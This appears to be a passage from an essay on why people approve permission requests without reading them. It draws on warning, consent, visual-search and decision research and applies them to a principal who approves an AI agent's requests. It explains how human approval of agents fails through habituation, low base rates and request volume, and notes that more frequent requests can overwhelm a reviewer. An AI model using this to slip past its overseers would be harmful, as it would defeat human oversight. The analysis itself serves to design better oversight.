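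The largest body of field evidence gives a more hopeful picture. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings recorded by Firefox and Chrome during ordinary use. Firefox users continued through only a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing (the use of fake sites to steal passwords), and Chrome users continued through a quarter. Firefox users continued through a third of SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure, while Chrome users continued through most of theirs.

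A universal tendency to ignore warnings can't explain such different results. Warning design probably explains part of the variation, since the two browsers presented the same kinds of danger differently. Differences between their users may matter too, since Firefox users may be more cautious than Chrome users and may visit different sites.

These results are compatible with habituation. Most people seldom see a malware warning, so they have little chance to get used to it, and it fills the whole page instead of appearing in a small box like dozens of others. Click-through rates, like doctors' override rates, also don't show whether people read a warning or responded to it correctly. Continuing past a warning can be correct, as when an employee knows that her company's internal site has an expired security certificate. Someone who turns back may not have read the warning, because a nervous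 user may close any page that looks alarming.

Permission screens on phones have had less success. Felt and colleagues studied the screens that Android displayed in 2012 before a user installed an app. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. Most apps asked for permissions, so a user would have seen the same kind of screen repeatedly, almost always without harm. Habituation can therefore explain the lack of attention, but not the lack of understanding. Making the box jiggle won't help a user who reads every word of a permission and misjudges what it allows, because she needs a clearer explanation.

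People may also misapply what they learned from an earlier warning. In another study that Vance and colleagues list, Sunshine and colleagues found that participants remembered how they had answered one security warning and gave the same answer to the next, even when the risk had changed. The Rotterdam doctors who mishandled the captopril alert made much the same mistake.

### Making people look, or asking less often

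In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had online participants dismiss the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14 percent immediately recognised the change, according to the summary by Vance and colleagues. A follow-up in 2014 compared four rates of exposure. When the dialog appeared more often, the proportion of participants who immediately recognised a change fell by two thirds.

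This is close to the principal's situation, in which a familiar box suddenly contains an important folder name. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tried designs that directed attention to the decisive text. The more successful ones briefly stopped people from proceeding, and they still worked better than an ordinary dialog after many repetitions. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón had used a milder version in 2007. They shuffled the buttons so that people couldn't click in the usual place without looking, and participants ignored the message less often in risky situations.

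Forcing people to look takes time on every request, including the harmless ones. A ten-second delay on each of eighty requests would take more than 13 minutes of the principal's time. The delay also doesn't ensure that she reads the text, since she may spend those ten seconds looking at something else.

Software makers can instead ask less often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems for AI agents, notes that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant more permissions than they should. Microsoft met this problem with Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007. Its User Account Control feature halted any change that needed administrator rights until the user approved it, and people soon complained about the frequent interruptions. In 2008, while developing Windows 7, Microsoft's engineers wrote publicly that they worried users were approving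 the prompts out of habit.

Windows 7 kept the feature but prompted users less often. By default, it stopped asking when users changed most Windows settings themselves but still asked when other programs tried to make changes. Many of Vista's prompts had asked people to confirm something they had just chosen to do, and people rarely have a reason to refuse such a prompt.

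## Consent forms and agreement by routine

Consent forms resemble an agent's approval requests more closely than drug alerts do, because the person who agrees gives someone else permission to act. Most people now agree to things constantly. A woman may click "I agree" for a weather app, a software update and a newsletter in a single morning, without consequence. When a genealogy website asks that afternoon whether it may share her DNA data with other companies, she clicks "I agree" just as quickly, out of a habit she formed when little was at stake.

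### Ploug and Holm's argument

Ploug and Holm (2013), in *Informed consent and routinisation*, argue that a consent like this can fail even when nobody has hidden anything. They are writing about patients, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Informed consent is valuable because it protects personal autonomy, a person's freedom to form and act on her own reasons and purposes without outside control.
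2. It protects autonomy by giving her room to reflect. The request prompts her to ask whether the proposed treatment fits her own plans and values.
3. Consent is routinised if, and only if, she gives or refuses it as an unreflective, habitual act.
4. Routinised consent therefore leaves out the reflection that made consent worth asking for, and no longer protects her autonomy.

Medical ethicists generally recognise three conditions for consent to serve its purpose. The patient must receive and understand adequate information, she must be competent to deliberate, and nobody may coerce or manipulate her. Ploug and Holm assume that all three hold and claim that routine is a further threat, so on their account the patient still has the capacity to decide when routine undermines her consent.

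They distinguish routinisation, which makes people more likely to say yes, from "consent fatigue". That term comes from debates about biobanks, which store tissue samples for research, where the worry is that people who are asked too often will stop consenting.

A habit of consenting may cover only one kind of decision, such as whether to have regular blood tests for a chronic illness. It may also spread to decisions that differ in substance, such as whether to have each of the various blood tests offered during pregnancy. The second habit is more worrying because one of those tests may have consequences that the others lack.

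### Does consent need fresh reflection?

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. A patient who thought hard about her first blood test doesn't obviously need to think about the fortieth. If nothing has changed, she is still acting on her earlier reasons, and it is hard to see how she has lost any autonomy.

There is also a problem with the claim that routine consent can fail even when the usual conditions hold. If the woman on the genealogy website never read what she agreed to, she didn't understand it, and the ordinary account already explains what is wrong with her consent. If she did read and understand it, it is less clear that clicking out of habit did any harm.

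In Ploug and Holm's antenatal example, a pregnant woman may understand that one blood test looks for anaemia and another estimates the chance of Down syndrome. But she may hold out her arm for the second as she did for the first, without considering whether she wants a result that could leave her deciding whether to continue the pregnancy. She understands the information but has not connected it with her own plans. This problem is narrower than that of people accepting terms and conditions they haven't read, and probably rarer.

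*Ethics of routine* (Kater-Kuipers, de Beaufort and colleagues, 2018) critically analyses what "routinisation" means in debates about prenatal screening.

### A survey of Danish internet users

Ploug and Holm surveyed 1,372 people, recruited mainly through Facebook, to find out whether consent becomes routine. They asked whether respondents read the conditions of use and privacy policies of various online services, and treated agreeing without reading as a sign of routine.

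Six of the categories were in common use: installing software, webmail, online banking, shopping, dealing with public authorities and social networking. Sixty percent of respondents did not read the conditions of use in at least two of these categories, and 10 percent did not read them in any. People were less likely to read updates than the original conditions, and the gap was widest for online shopping, at 36.5 percentage points.

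Respondents who didn't read the texts could tick reasons from a list. Between 40 percent (for health sites) and 72 percent (for installing software) said they had to read such texts too often, that the texts were all the same, or both. These answers fit routinisation well. Others said they trusted the provider or had little to lose, and for social networks 24 percent gave only reasons of this sort. Ploug and Holm accept that such people may have reflected on the service in general, even though they ignored its conditions.

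The survey is better at showing that people don't read than at showing why. Its respondents were not a random sample, and some probably claimed to read more than they do. The figures for updates may exaggerate the problem, because many services change their conditions without asking users to agree again, so users may never have noticed a change. The survey also measures routine by whether people read, so it can't isolate the case the argument is about, in which a person understands the request and still doesn't reflect on it.

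### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

If people carry a habit of agreeing from one occasion to another, they should agree more readily when a new request looks like familiar ones. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, tested this on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They showed a typical consent dialog in twelve versions (a 2 × 2 × 3 design), which differed, among other things, in how politely they asked and whether the button text made clear that the decision was voluntary.

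In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, people were less likely to agree when the request was polite or when the buttons pointed to a voluntary decision. Findings in social psychology had suggested that politeness would win more consent. Böhme and Köpsell attribute the result to years of licence agreements, which people must accept before they can use a program. These had trained users to accept anything similar, and the more closely a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Politeness may still have increased consent slightly, but making the dialog look less like a licence agreement reduced it more.

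Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A button that presents the choice as voluntary also tells people they can refuse, and some may have refused because they now knew this. To separate careful answers from automatic ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help. The result is striking because the participants had chosen to use a privacy tool and so presumably cared about privacy more than most people do.

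The experiment by Vance and colleagues with Batman pictures supports the same conclusion, since participants shared their location more readily after dismissing a series of similar-looking boxes. Hossain and colleagues expect approval prompts from AI agents to have the same problem. As with a licence agreement, the work continues only if the person says yes.

### How much of the terms people read

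Very few people open a licence agreement unless they have to. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review of research on contract terms and privacy policies, describes a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen that tracked the web browsing of more than 90,000 American households. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement.

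In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 participants to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Participants could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" option, and 74 percent did, but everyone saw the terms of service.

| Document | Time needed at normal reading speed | Average time spent | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | 29–32 minutes | 73 seconds, among those who didn't skip it | 97% |
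| Terms of service | 15–17 minutes | 51 seconds | 93% |

The terms stated that NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and employers, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment for access. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

That famous figure adds little to the reading times. Someone who spends 51 seconds on a text that takes at least 15 minutes can read about a twentieth of it, and will probably miss any given clause, whatever it says. The figure also supports only limited conclusions, because no court would enforce the clause about a child, and people who skip terms of service may be relying on the law to strike out anything outrageous.

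Participants who declined the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading may have changed their minds, or wary people may both read more and refuse more. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms, which suggests that length is part of the reason people skip them. Many regarded the policies as a nuisance that kept them from the service.

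People don't seem to spend much less time on a short policy than on a long one. *Bolder is better*, a paper on concise privacy notices, compares the 7,977-word NameDrop policy with a 451-word policy from another experiment, on which participants spent about a minute. At 280 words a minute, a person could read more than half of the short policy in that minute, but only about 4 percent of the long one. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants and the NameDrop average excludes everyone who skipped the policy.

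Lack of expertise doesn't explain the neglect. The Behavioural Insights Team also cites a survey of 144 computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Fewer than 11 percent in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited.

All of these studies infer a lack of understanding from a lack of reading. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that measured understanding with a quiz on the policy. Some versions required participants who scored below 80 percent to review the policy and retake the quiz. In the versions without this requirement, 97.3 percent of participants who scored below 80 percent consented anyway. They might have consented even if they had understood the policy, since a person can get a question about data storage wrong and still want the service on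 its actual terms.

### Cookie banners

Cookie banners most resemble the principal's eighty requests, because people see them many times a day and they are nearly identical. Visitors choose whether to let a website store small files that, among other uses, let advertisers track them. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019), a field study of visitors to a website, found that those who answered a simple banner took a median of 4 to 5 seconds, and 7 to 8 seconds when the banner listed categories of cookies or individual companies.

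A visitor who answers quickly may simply be applying a view they already hold about cookies, so we can't tell whether the answer is a bad one without knowing what they wanted. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, came closer to finding this out in an experiment with 150 university students in two countries. Some students saw a dialog with a highlighted button that accepted every use of cookies at once, whichever boxes they had ticked. They agreed to more uses than students without the button, were worse at recalling what they had agreed to, and regretted their choice more often when reminded of it.

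The regret is good evidence that some of these students had agreed to things they didn't want, but it shows the influence of a button, not of repetition. Other findings suggest that habit matters too. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, by Graßl and colleagues, reports an experiment with 228 people in which most participants agreed to every cookie request regardless of its design. In *Cookie Disclaimers*, by Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022), users gave habituation as one of their reasons for accepting all cookies. Neither finding rules out indifference, since someone who doesn't mind tracking will also accept every time.

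Even a conscientious person could hardly read every notice carefully. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year, or five full working weeks, to read the privacy policies of the sites she visited.

Website owners have little reason to limit how many requests they show users. Böhme and Grossklags argue in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) that each needless request uses up attention needed for other requests. This loss affects the user and whoever next has something important to ask them, not the owner who added the request.

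### Reform in the European Union

European law has increased the number of requests in an effort to make consent meaningful. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, consent must be informed, unambiguous and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time. A website that wants personal data for several purposes must offer a separate choice for each. Machuletz and Böhme cite a study in which 62 percent of the websites sampled displayed cookie notices by June 2018.

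In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Some low-risk uses, such as counting a site's own visitors, would no longer need consent. Websites would have to let people refuse with a single click and could not ask again for six months after a refusal. The proposal would also provide for browsers to pass on a person's choices automatically.

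The six-month bar addresses a weakness in any system of repeated requests. If a website can ask again at every visit, a visitor who wants to keep her data has to refuse every time, because agreeing once is enough to give it up.

The browser setting revives an older idea. Machuletz and Böhme describe P3P, a discontinued standard that let websites publish their privacy policies in a form that software could read and compare with a user's preferences. The browser setting would replace hundreds of routine answers with one decision that a person has time to think about, but she would have to make it before knowing which websites would rely on it.

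## Why rare dangers are missed and approving unread can be reasonable

People learn from experience that nearly everything they agree to without reading turns out to be harmless. They may then give the next request little attention because they expect nothing to be wrong with it, even if they aren't tired, rushed or used to how the approval box looks.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The share of dangerous requests a reviewer catches depends on both her sensitivity and her criterion, which signal detection theory treats separately. Sensitivity is how well she can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and her criterion is how suspicious she must be before she refuses a request.

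Each request makes the principal suspicious to some degree. Dangerous requests arouse more suspicion on average than harmless ones, but some harmless deletions look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which she refuses. If she raises it, she refuses fewer harmless requests but also fewer dangerous ones, and *d′* stays the same.

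The best place for the criterion depends on the base rate *b* and on what each mistake costs. To keep her expected losses as low as possible, she should refuse only when what she sees is at least this many times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one:

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval)

As danger becomes rarer, a reviewer needs stronger evidence to refuse a request. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who treats approving a dangerous request and refusing a safe one as equally bad. It assumes that her suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for safe and dangerous requests.

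| Base rate | Dangerous requests she refuses | Harmless requests she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.002% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is as perceptive as the one in the top row, and she makes as few mistakes as anyone with her sensitivity could. Yet she approves 98 percent of the dangerous requests. That policy would be terrible if a wrong approval destroyed tax records and a wrong refusal wasted a minute, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong approval does 499 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, her best criterion at a base rate of 0.2 percent is the one in the top row.

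### Searching for rare targets

People do shift their criterion in roughly this way. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment in which 20 young adults looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Ten of them missed 10 percent of the tools at a base rate of 50 percent, 19 percent at a base rate of 10 percent, and 31 percent at a base rate of 2 percent. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4, 10 and 10 percent. Many of the misses were therefore made by people who had seen the tool but had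 fallen into a rhythm of answering "absent". A principal who makes the same slip realises it just after pressing "Allow", when the folder may already be deleted.

Slips explain only part of the effect, because in harder searches, such as those through X-ray images of luggage, people miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they can correct themselves. Haste doesn't fully explain it either. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98 percent of the bags contained a target. Observers shifted their criterion the other way and raised more false alarms, but they didn't give the very common answer, "present", any faster.

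The best summary of this research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which is compatible with no difference. The true criterion shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

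The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare the targets are from a long run of confirmed "absent" answers. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead begin to count borderline items as targets. A principal rarely gets explicit feedback on her approvals, but she can easily mistake the absence of trouble for confirmation. If she wrongly lets an agent delete her tax records, the approval may seem correct until she next needs them.

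Professionals also miss rare targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) report this of trained screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital screening service's ordinary workload over nine months. The base rate of cancer stayed at about 1 percent, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

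Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the base rate. But they argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real and waiting for results. They also think the bias is usually sensible, since someone who glimpses what might be a flying saucer is wise to doubt it.

In most of these experiments, targets appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but a smartphone game about airport security provides data on rarer ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The study itself, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, drew on millions of searches. Players evidently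 learned how common each item was, as well as how often bags contained something illegal. By analogy, a principal who refuses an agent's purchases fairly often might still miss a dangerous deletion if dangerous deletions are much rarer than bad purchases.

The experiments may overstate how hard it is to spot danger in an approval request, because a request may state the danger in plain words, while a searcher has to find a small object in a cluttered picture. They may also understate how often people don't try, because a searcher has to look at every picture to do the task, while a principal can press "Allow" without looking.

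### Attempts at a cure

Researchers have had little success in helping people find rare targets more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists what they have tried. Using eye trackers to show people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at made no difference. Delaying people's answers didn't stop them from missing a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Neither did filming them, though it improved their searching in general. Results are mixed on whether a second searcher helps.

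The most promising method is to make targets seem more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, of which only one worked. In that attempt, people saw short bursts of images with many targets and were told whether they were right, but the bursts also led to more false alarms. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 test images with known targets among 250 real ones, only a tenth of which contained a target. Participants found more of the real targets, took about a quarter of a second longer before answering "absent", and raised hardly any false alarms. In later experiments, however, the test images only helped people find targets that resembled those in the test images.

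It is less clear whether people can overcome the effect by trying. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over it and can't cancel it by telling themselves the task is important. The title of a newer paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, suggests that motivation can help.

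### Crying wolf and trusting the machine

People also learn how often to believe alarms. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz described experiments in which he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he warned them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

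This is good evidence that people learn the base rate but poor evidence that they use it well. If three alarms in four are true and a true one is worth answering, a student who can't tell which are true should usually answer them all. If she answers only three in four, she ignores a quarter of the true ones for no good reason. At a base rate of 0.2 percent, the same habit would lead a principal to examine one request in 500, and she would almost never pick the right one. That extrapolation is very uncertain, since even the rarest true alarms in the experiment were more than a hundred times as common.

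A person who is losing trust in an alarm may also be coming to trust the machine it is meant to warn her about. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency is checking an automatic system less closely than one should, typically after it has worked well for some time. Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself, and so missing a problem the system didn't flag or following its advice when it is wrong. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Complacency appears mainly when other work competes for people's attention, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

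Both kinds of learning encourage a principal to approve requests unread. Each harmless request is a false alarm from the safeguard and a success for the agent, so after seventy-nine of them she has less reason to believe the safeguard's warnings and more reason to trust the agent. She is probably also doing something else, since people use agents to free themselves for other work.

### What it costs to read a request

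Her trust may be reasonable. Reading a request takes time, *t*, and it helps only if the request is dangerous and she notices. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate when she reads, and *H* the average harm from a dangerous request, then reading pays when

*t* < *b* × *c* × *H*, or equivalently *H* > *t* / (*b* × *c*)

Suppose 2 in 1,000 of an agent's requests are dangerous, and its principal needs 30 seconds to read each request carefully and catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones. Reading is worthwhile only if the average harm from a dangerous request exceeds 30 / (0.002 × 0.8) = 18,750 seconds, or about 5.2 hours, of her work. She has to read an average of 625 requests for every dangerous one she stops. At 80 requests a day, she would spend 40 minutes a day reading and stop a dangerous request about every eight days.

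These figures are only illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If 2 percent of requests were dangerous, it would fall from 5.2 hours to about 31 minutes. If instead she could judge a request equally well in five seconds, it would fall to 52 minutes. If careful reading also led her to refuse one harmless request in a hundred by mistake, losing ten minutes each time, the threshold would rise from 5.2 hours to about 6.2.

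Whether she can undo the harm matters even more. If a deleted folder goes to a bin and she notices in time to restore it, which takes ten minutes, reading saves her an average of about one second per request, too little to justify spending 30 seconds on each. If the agent permanently deletes her tax records and she needs 80 hours to reconstruct them, reading saves her more than seven minutes per request, so she should read every one. Some losses, such as the only photographs of a dead parent, can't be measured in hours of work.

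The calculation also changes if other people suffer some of the harm. An employee who approves an agent's changes to a database of customer records might bear only a tenth of the harm from a mistake. Reading the changes is then in her own interest only if the total harm from a mistake averages more than 52 hours. If it averages between 5.2 and 52 hours, approving unread is in her interest but leaves people worse off overall.

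### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made the same kind of argument about computer security. He argued that users were right to reject advice to choose strong passwords and heed warnings, though experts often called them lazy for it, because following the advice burdened them more than the attacks did. Economists call this kind of choice rational inattention. People have limited attention, so they ignore whatever is unlikely to be worth it.

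One of his examples is an attack that hits 1 percent of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. Even advice that prevents every such attack must take each user less than a second a day, or it wastes more time than it saves. He estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each person online. If they all spent a minute a day checking web addresses, that time would be worth about $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. He found no evidence that a warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved anybody from harm.

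Herley thought the security advice had some use, but he objected that experts justify it by the worst-case harm, while users face the average harm. If a fraction *p* of users fall victim in a year, the worst case is 1/*p* times as bad as the average, or about 270 times for phishing. Banks also repaid most stolen money, so users had even less to gain from being careful.

The argument works well for harms that are frequent enough to count and small enough to repair. One weakness is how it measures the benefit of a warning. Herley observes that criminals avoided certificates because they didn't want to set off the warnings, so the warnings may have prevented attacks that never showed up in his figures. If everyone ignored the warnings, criminals would have less reason to avoid setting them off.

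A more serious difficulty is that the average harm may depend on events too rare for anyone to learn from. Suppose 99 percent of dangerous requests lose the principal ten minutes each and the remaining 1 percent lose her 2,000 hours. The average is then about 20 hours lost, well above the threshold of 5.2, so she ought to read the requests. But only one request in 50,000 is disastrous. At eighty a day, she would wait 625 days, on average, to meet the first. Until then, she would see only mistakes that lose her ten minutes and would have reason to conclude that reading is a waste of time. Herley credits users with understanding the risks better than experts do. He may be right about everyday nuisances, but in a case like this one users' experience would mislead them.

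Even when approving requests unread is the better policy on average, it is the wrong choice for the request that deletes the tax records. A defender can say that any policy sometimes turns out badly, just as a person who sensibly declines insurance may still lose her house. That defence is weaker if she could have recognised the exception with little effort. With a two-second glance at the words "permanently delete", she would have seen that this request was riskier than the seventy-nine before it and worth the other 28 seconds needed to read it properly. It was reasonable not to read all eighty with equal care, but less reasonable to approve them all without a glance.

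### Is it fatigue?

"Fatigue" is the wrong word when a person approves requests because she has learned to expect no danger. Rest relieves fatigue, but after resting she would still know that the last five hundred requests were harmless.

The search experiments offer some support for this distinction. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's participants started with the rare targets and half ended with them, and the order made no systematic difference to how many they missed. If accumulated tiredness had caused the misses, people should have missed fewer rare targets when they started with them. This isn't conclusive, because the rare-target block was five times as long as the others and may have been tiring in itself, even with breaks. The radiologists did better in a three-hour session with many cancers than in their ordinary work with few.

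People's attention may also lapse when they are neither tired nor convinced that looking isn't worthwhile. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and titled their paper *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, the shift in criterion explains less than the meta-analysis suggests. A well-rested person's mind can wander too, especially during a task in which almost nothing happens.

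A principal's approvals over several weeks would be better evidence of why she approves requests unread than any single approval. If she reads carefully each morning but stops by the afternoon, the likely causes are tiredness, overload or habituation, all of which ease with time away. If she stops reading after the first two weeks and doesn't start again after a holiday, she has probably learned that the requests are harmless, and more rest won't get her reading again.

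## Time pressure and the rate at which requests arrive

A principal who has learned that requests are nearly always harmless may stop reading them, even when few arrive. A principal who tries to read every request can still approve a bad one if requests arrive faster than she can judge them.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists often explain quick choices between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough, and then gives that answer. In its simplest form,

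*dx* = *v* *dt* + noise

For a principal with an approval request in front of her, the parts of the model mean the following:

- *x* is how far she leans towards allowing or refusing at a given moment, and *dx* is how much that changes in a very short time *dt*.
- *v*, the drift, is the average rate at which the request gives her evidence. A harmless request pushes her towards "allow" and a dangerous one towards "refuse". The push is strong if the message says "permanently delete your only copies" and close to zero if it is a line of code she can't read.
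- The noise covers everything that moves her at random, such as a misread word or a reassuring folder name. It can carry her to the wrong answer even when the drift points to the right one.
- She answers when *x* reaches one of two thresholds, one for "allow" and one for "refuse". The further apart they are, the more evidence she needs.
- Her starting point is where *x* stands before she has read anything. If she expects to say yes, she starts closer to "allow".

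The tutorial *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* adds the time she needs to take in the box and press the button, neither of which affects her choice.

When people hurry, they decide on less evidence, so they answer sooner and make more mistakes. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains that experimenters can produce this change just by telling people to be quick. But as the paper's title indicates, a reward can make people both faster and more accurate.

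The table shows the model applied to an invented reviewer. Her drift is 0.3 units a second, and her noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit over a second. Each threshold is 5 units from the middle when she takes her time and 2.5 units when she hurries. If she expects to say yes, she starts halfway between the middle and "allow".

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests she allows | Harmless requests she refuses | Average time on a harmless request |
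|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no expectation | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15.1 seconds |
| Hurried, no expectation | 18% | 18% | 5.3 seconds |
| Unhurried, expects to say yes | 22% | 0.9% | 8.0 seconds |
| Hurried, expects to say yes | 44% | 5.9% | 3.2 seconds |

Hurrying cuts the reviewer's decision time by about two-thirds but makes her almost four times as likely to be wrong. Expecting to approve seems much better to her, because she takes about half as long on harmless requests and hardly ever blocks one by mistake. The drawback is apparent only when a request is dangerous, which is rare.

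A low base rate of harmful requests can create that expectation by itself. A principal who knows that 99 requests in 100 are harmless is already 99 percent sure before she reads one, while the unhurried reviewer in the top row is about 95 percent sure when she answers.

These figures shouldn't be taken as predictions. Researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices, such as which way some dots are moving, although *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* mentions an application to a task that takes several seconds. Moving dots also provide evidence steadily, whereas a written request provides it unevenly. One word, such as "permanently", may settle the matter, and a principal who presses "Allow" before reading it has missed nearly all of the evidence.

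### What people do under a deadline

In the model, people in a hurry decide in the same way but with less evidence. They may also change how they decide, and *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) introduced a way to observe this. Sixteen students each made 40 choices, each among four gambles that paid up to $9.99. The payoffs and probabilities were hidden behind 20 boxes on a computer screen. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the computer could record which facts a student looked at, in what order and for how long. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit, and the rest had none.

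With the time limit, students opened boxes 16.7 times per choice on average, compared with 35 times without it, so they must have left several boxes unopened. Each look lasted 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40 percent instead of 37) and on the probabilities. They moved somewhat towards comparing all four gambles on one outcome at a time, instead of working out what each gamble was worth as a whole. Payne and colleagues took this as a switch to simpler rules, but the evidence is mixed because one measure of the switch was significant and another narrowly missed significance.

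Ten other students had 25 seconds. They also sped up, from 0.65 to 0.56 seconds per look, but they barely narrowed their attention and showed no sign of changing their rules. Payne and colleagues suggested that people under growing time pressure first speed up, then attend to fewer facts, and only then switch to simpler rules. This order is plausible, but it is a hypothesis based on comparing two small groups. Nobody tightened the deadline step by step for the same person to see what changed first.

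An approver short of time might read each message faster, or consider fewer facts, for example by reading the folder's name but not its location. They might also switch to a simpler rule, such as "refuse anything permanent, allow the rest", or just "allow".

Simple decision rules can work better when time is short. Payne and colleagues also simulated ten decision rules on a computer. With unlimited time, the most accurate rule weighed every fact about every option. With very little time, time ran out before that rule had covered every option, and cruder rules that checked all the options on the most important point did better. On this reasoning, a principal with eighty requests and ten minutes would do better to scan them all for the word "delete" than to read the first twenty carefully.

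The students also adapted. The 15-second limit made their choices considerably less accurate at first, but by the second half of the session they chose about as well with it as without it. They had a chance of winning real money and no button to dismiss the problem, whereas a principal under pressure can always click "Allow" to dismiss a request.

A principal who approves an agent's requests seldom faces a fixed deadline. Most of the pressure on her comes from the work that stands still while she reads. *When time is money* tested this kind of pressure, in which every moment of delay lowers the payoff. Participants who aimed to choose accurately had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort. If delaying an agent does more harm than its mistakes would, a careful principal could lose more from the delay than she gains from the added accuracy.

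### How a queue builds up

Suppose that a principal needs one minute on average to review a request, so she can review 60 an hour if she does nothing else. It would seem that she can comfortably handle anything up to 60. But requests don't arrive at even intervals, and she can't use a lull at ten o'clock to answer the burst that comes at half past. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the result:

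average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (requests she can review per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

At 40 requests an hour, this is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 40 | 3 minutes | 2 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 |
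| 60 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When requests rise from 40 to 57 an hour, the workload grows by less than half, but the delay becomes almost seven times as long. An agent that asks slightly more often can therefore make a manageable workload unmanageable, and the principal may have little warning.

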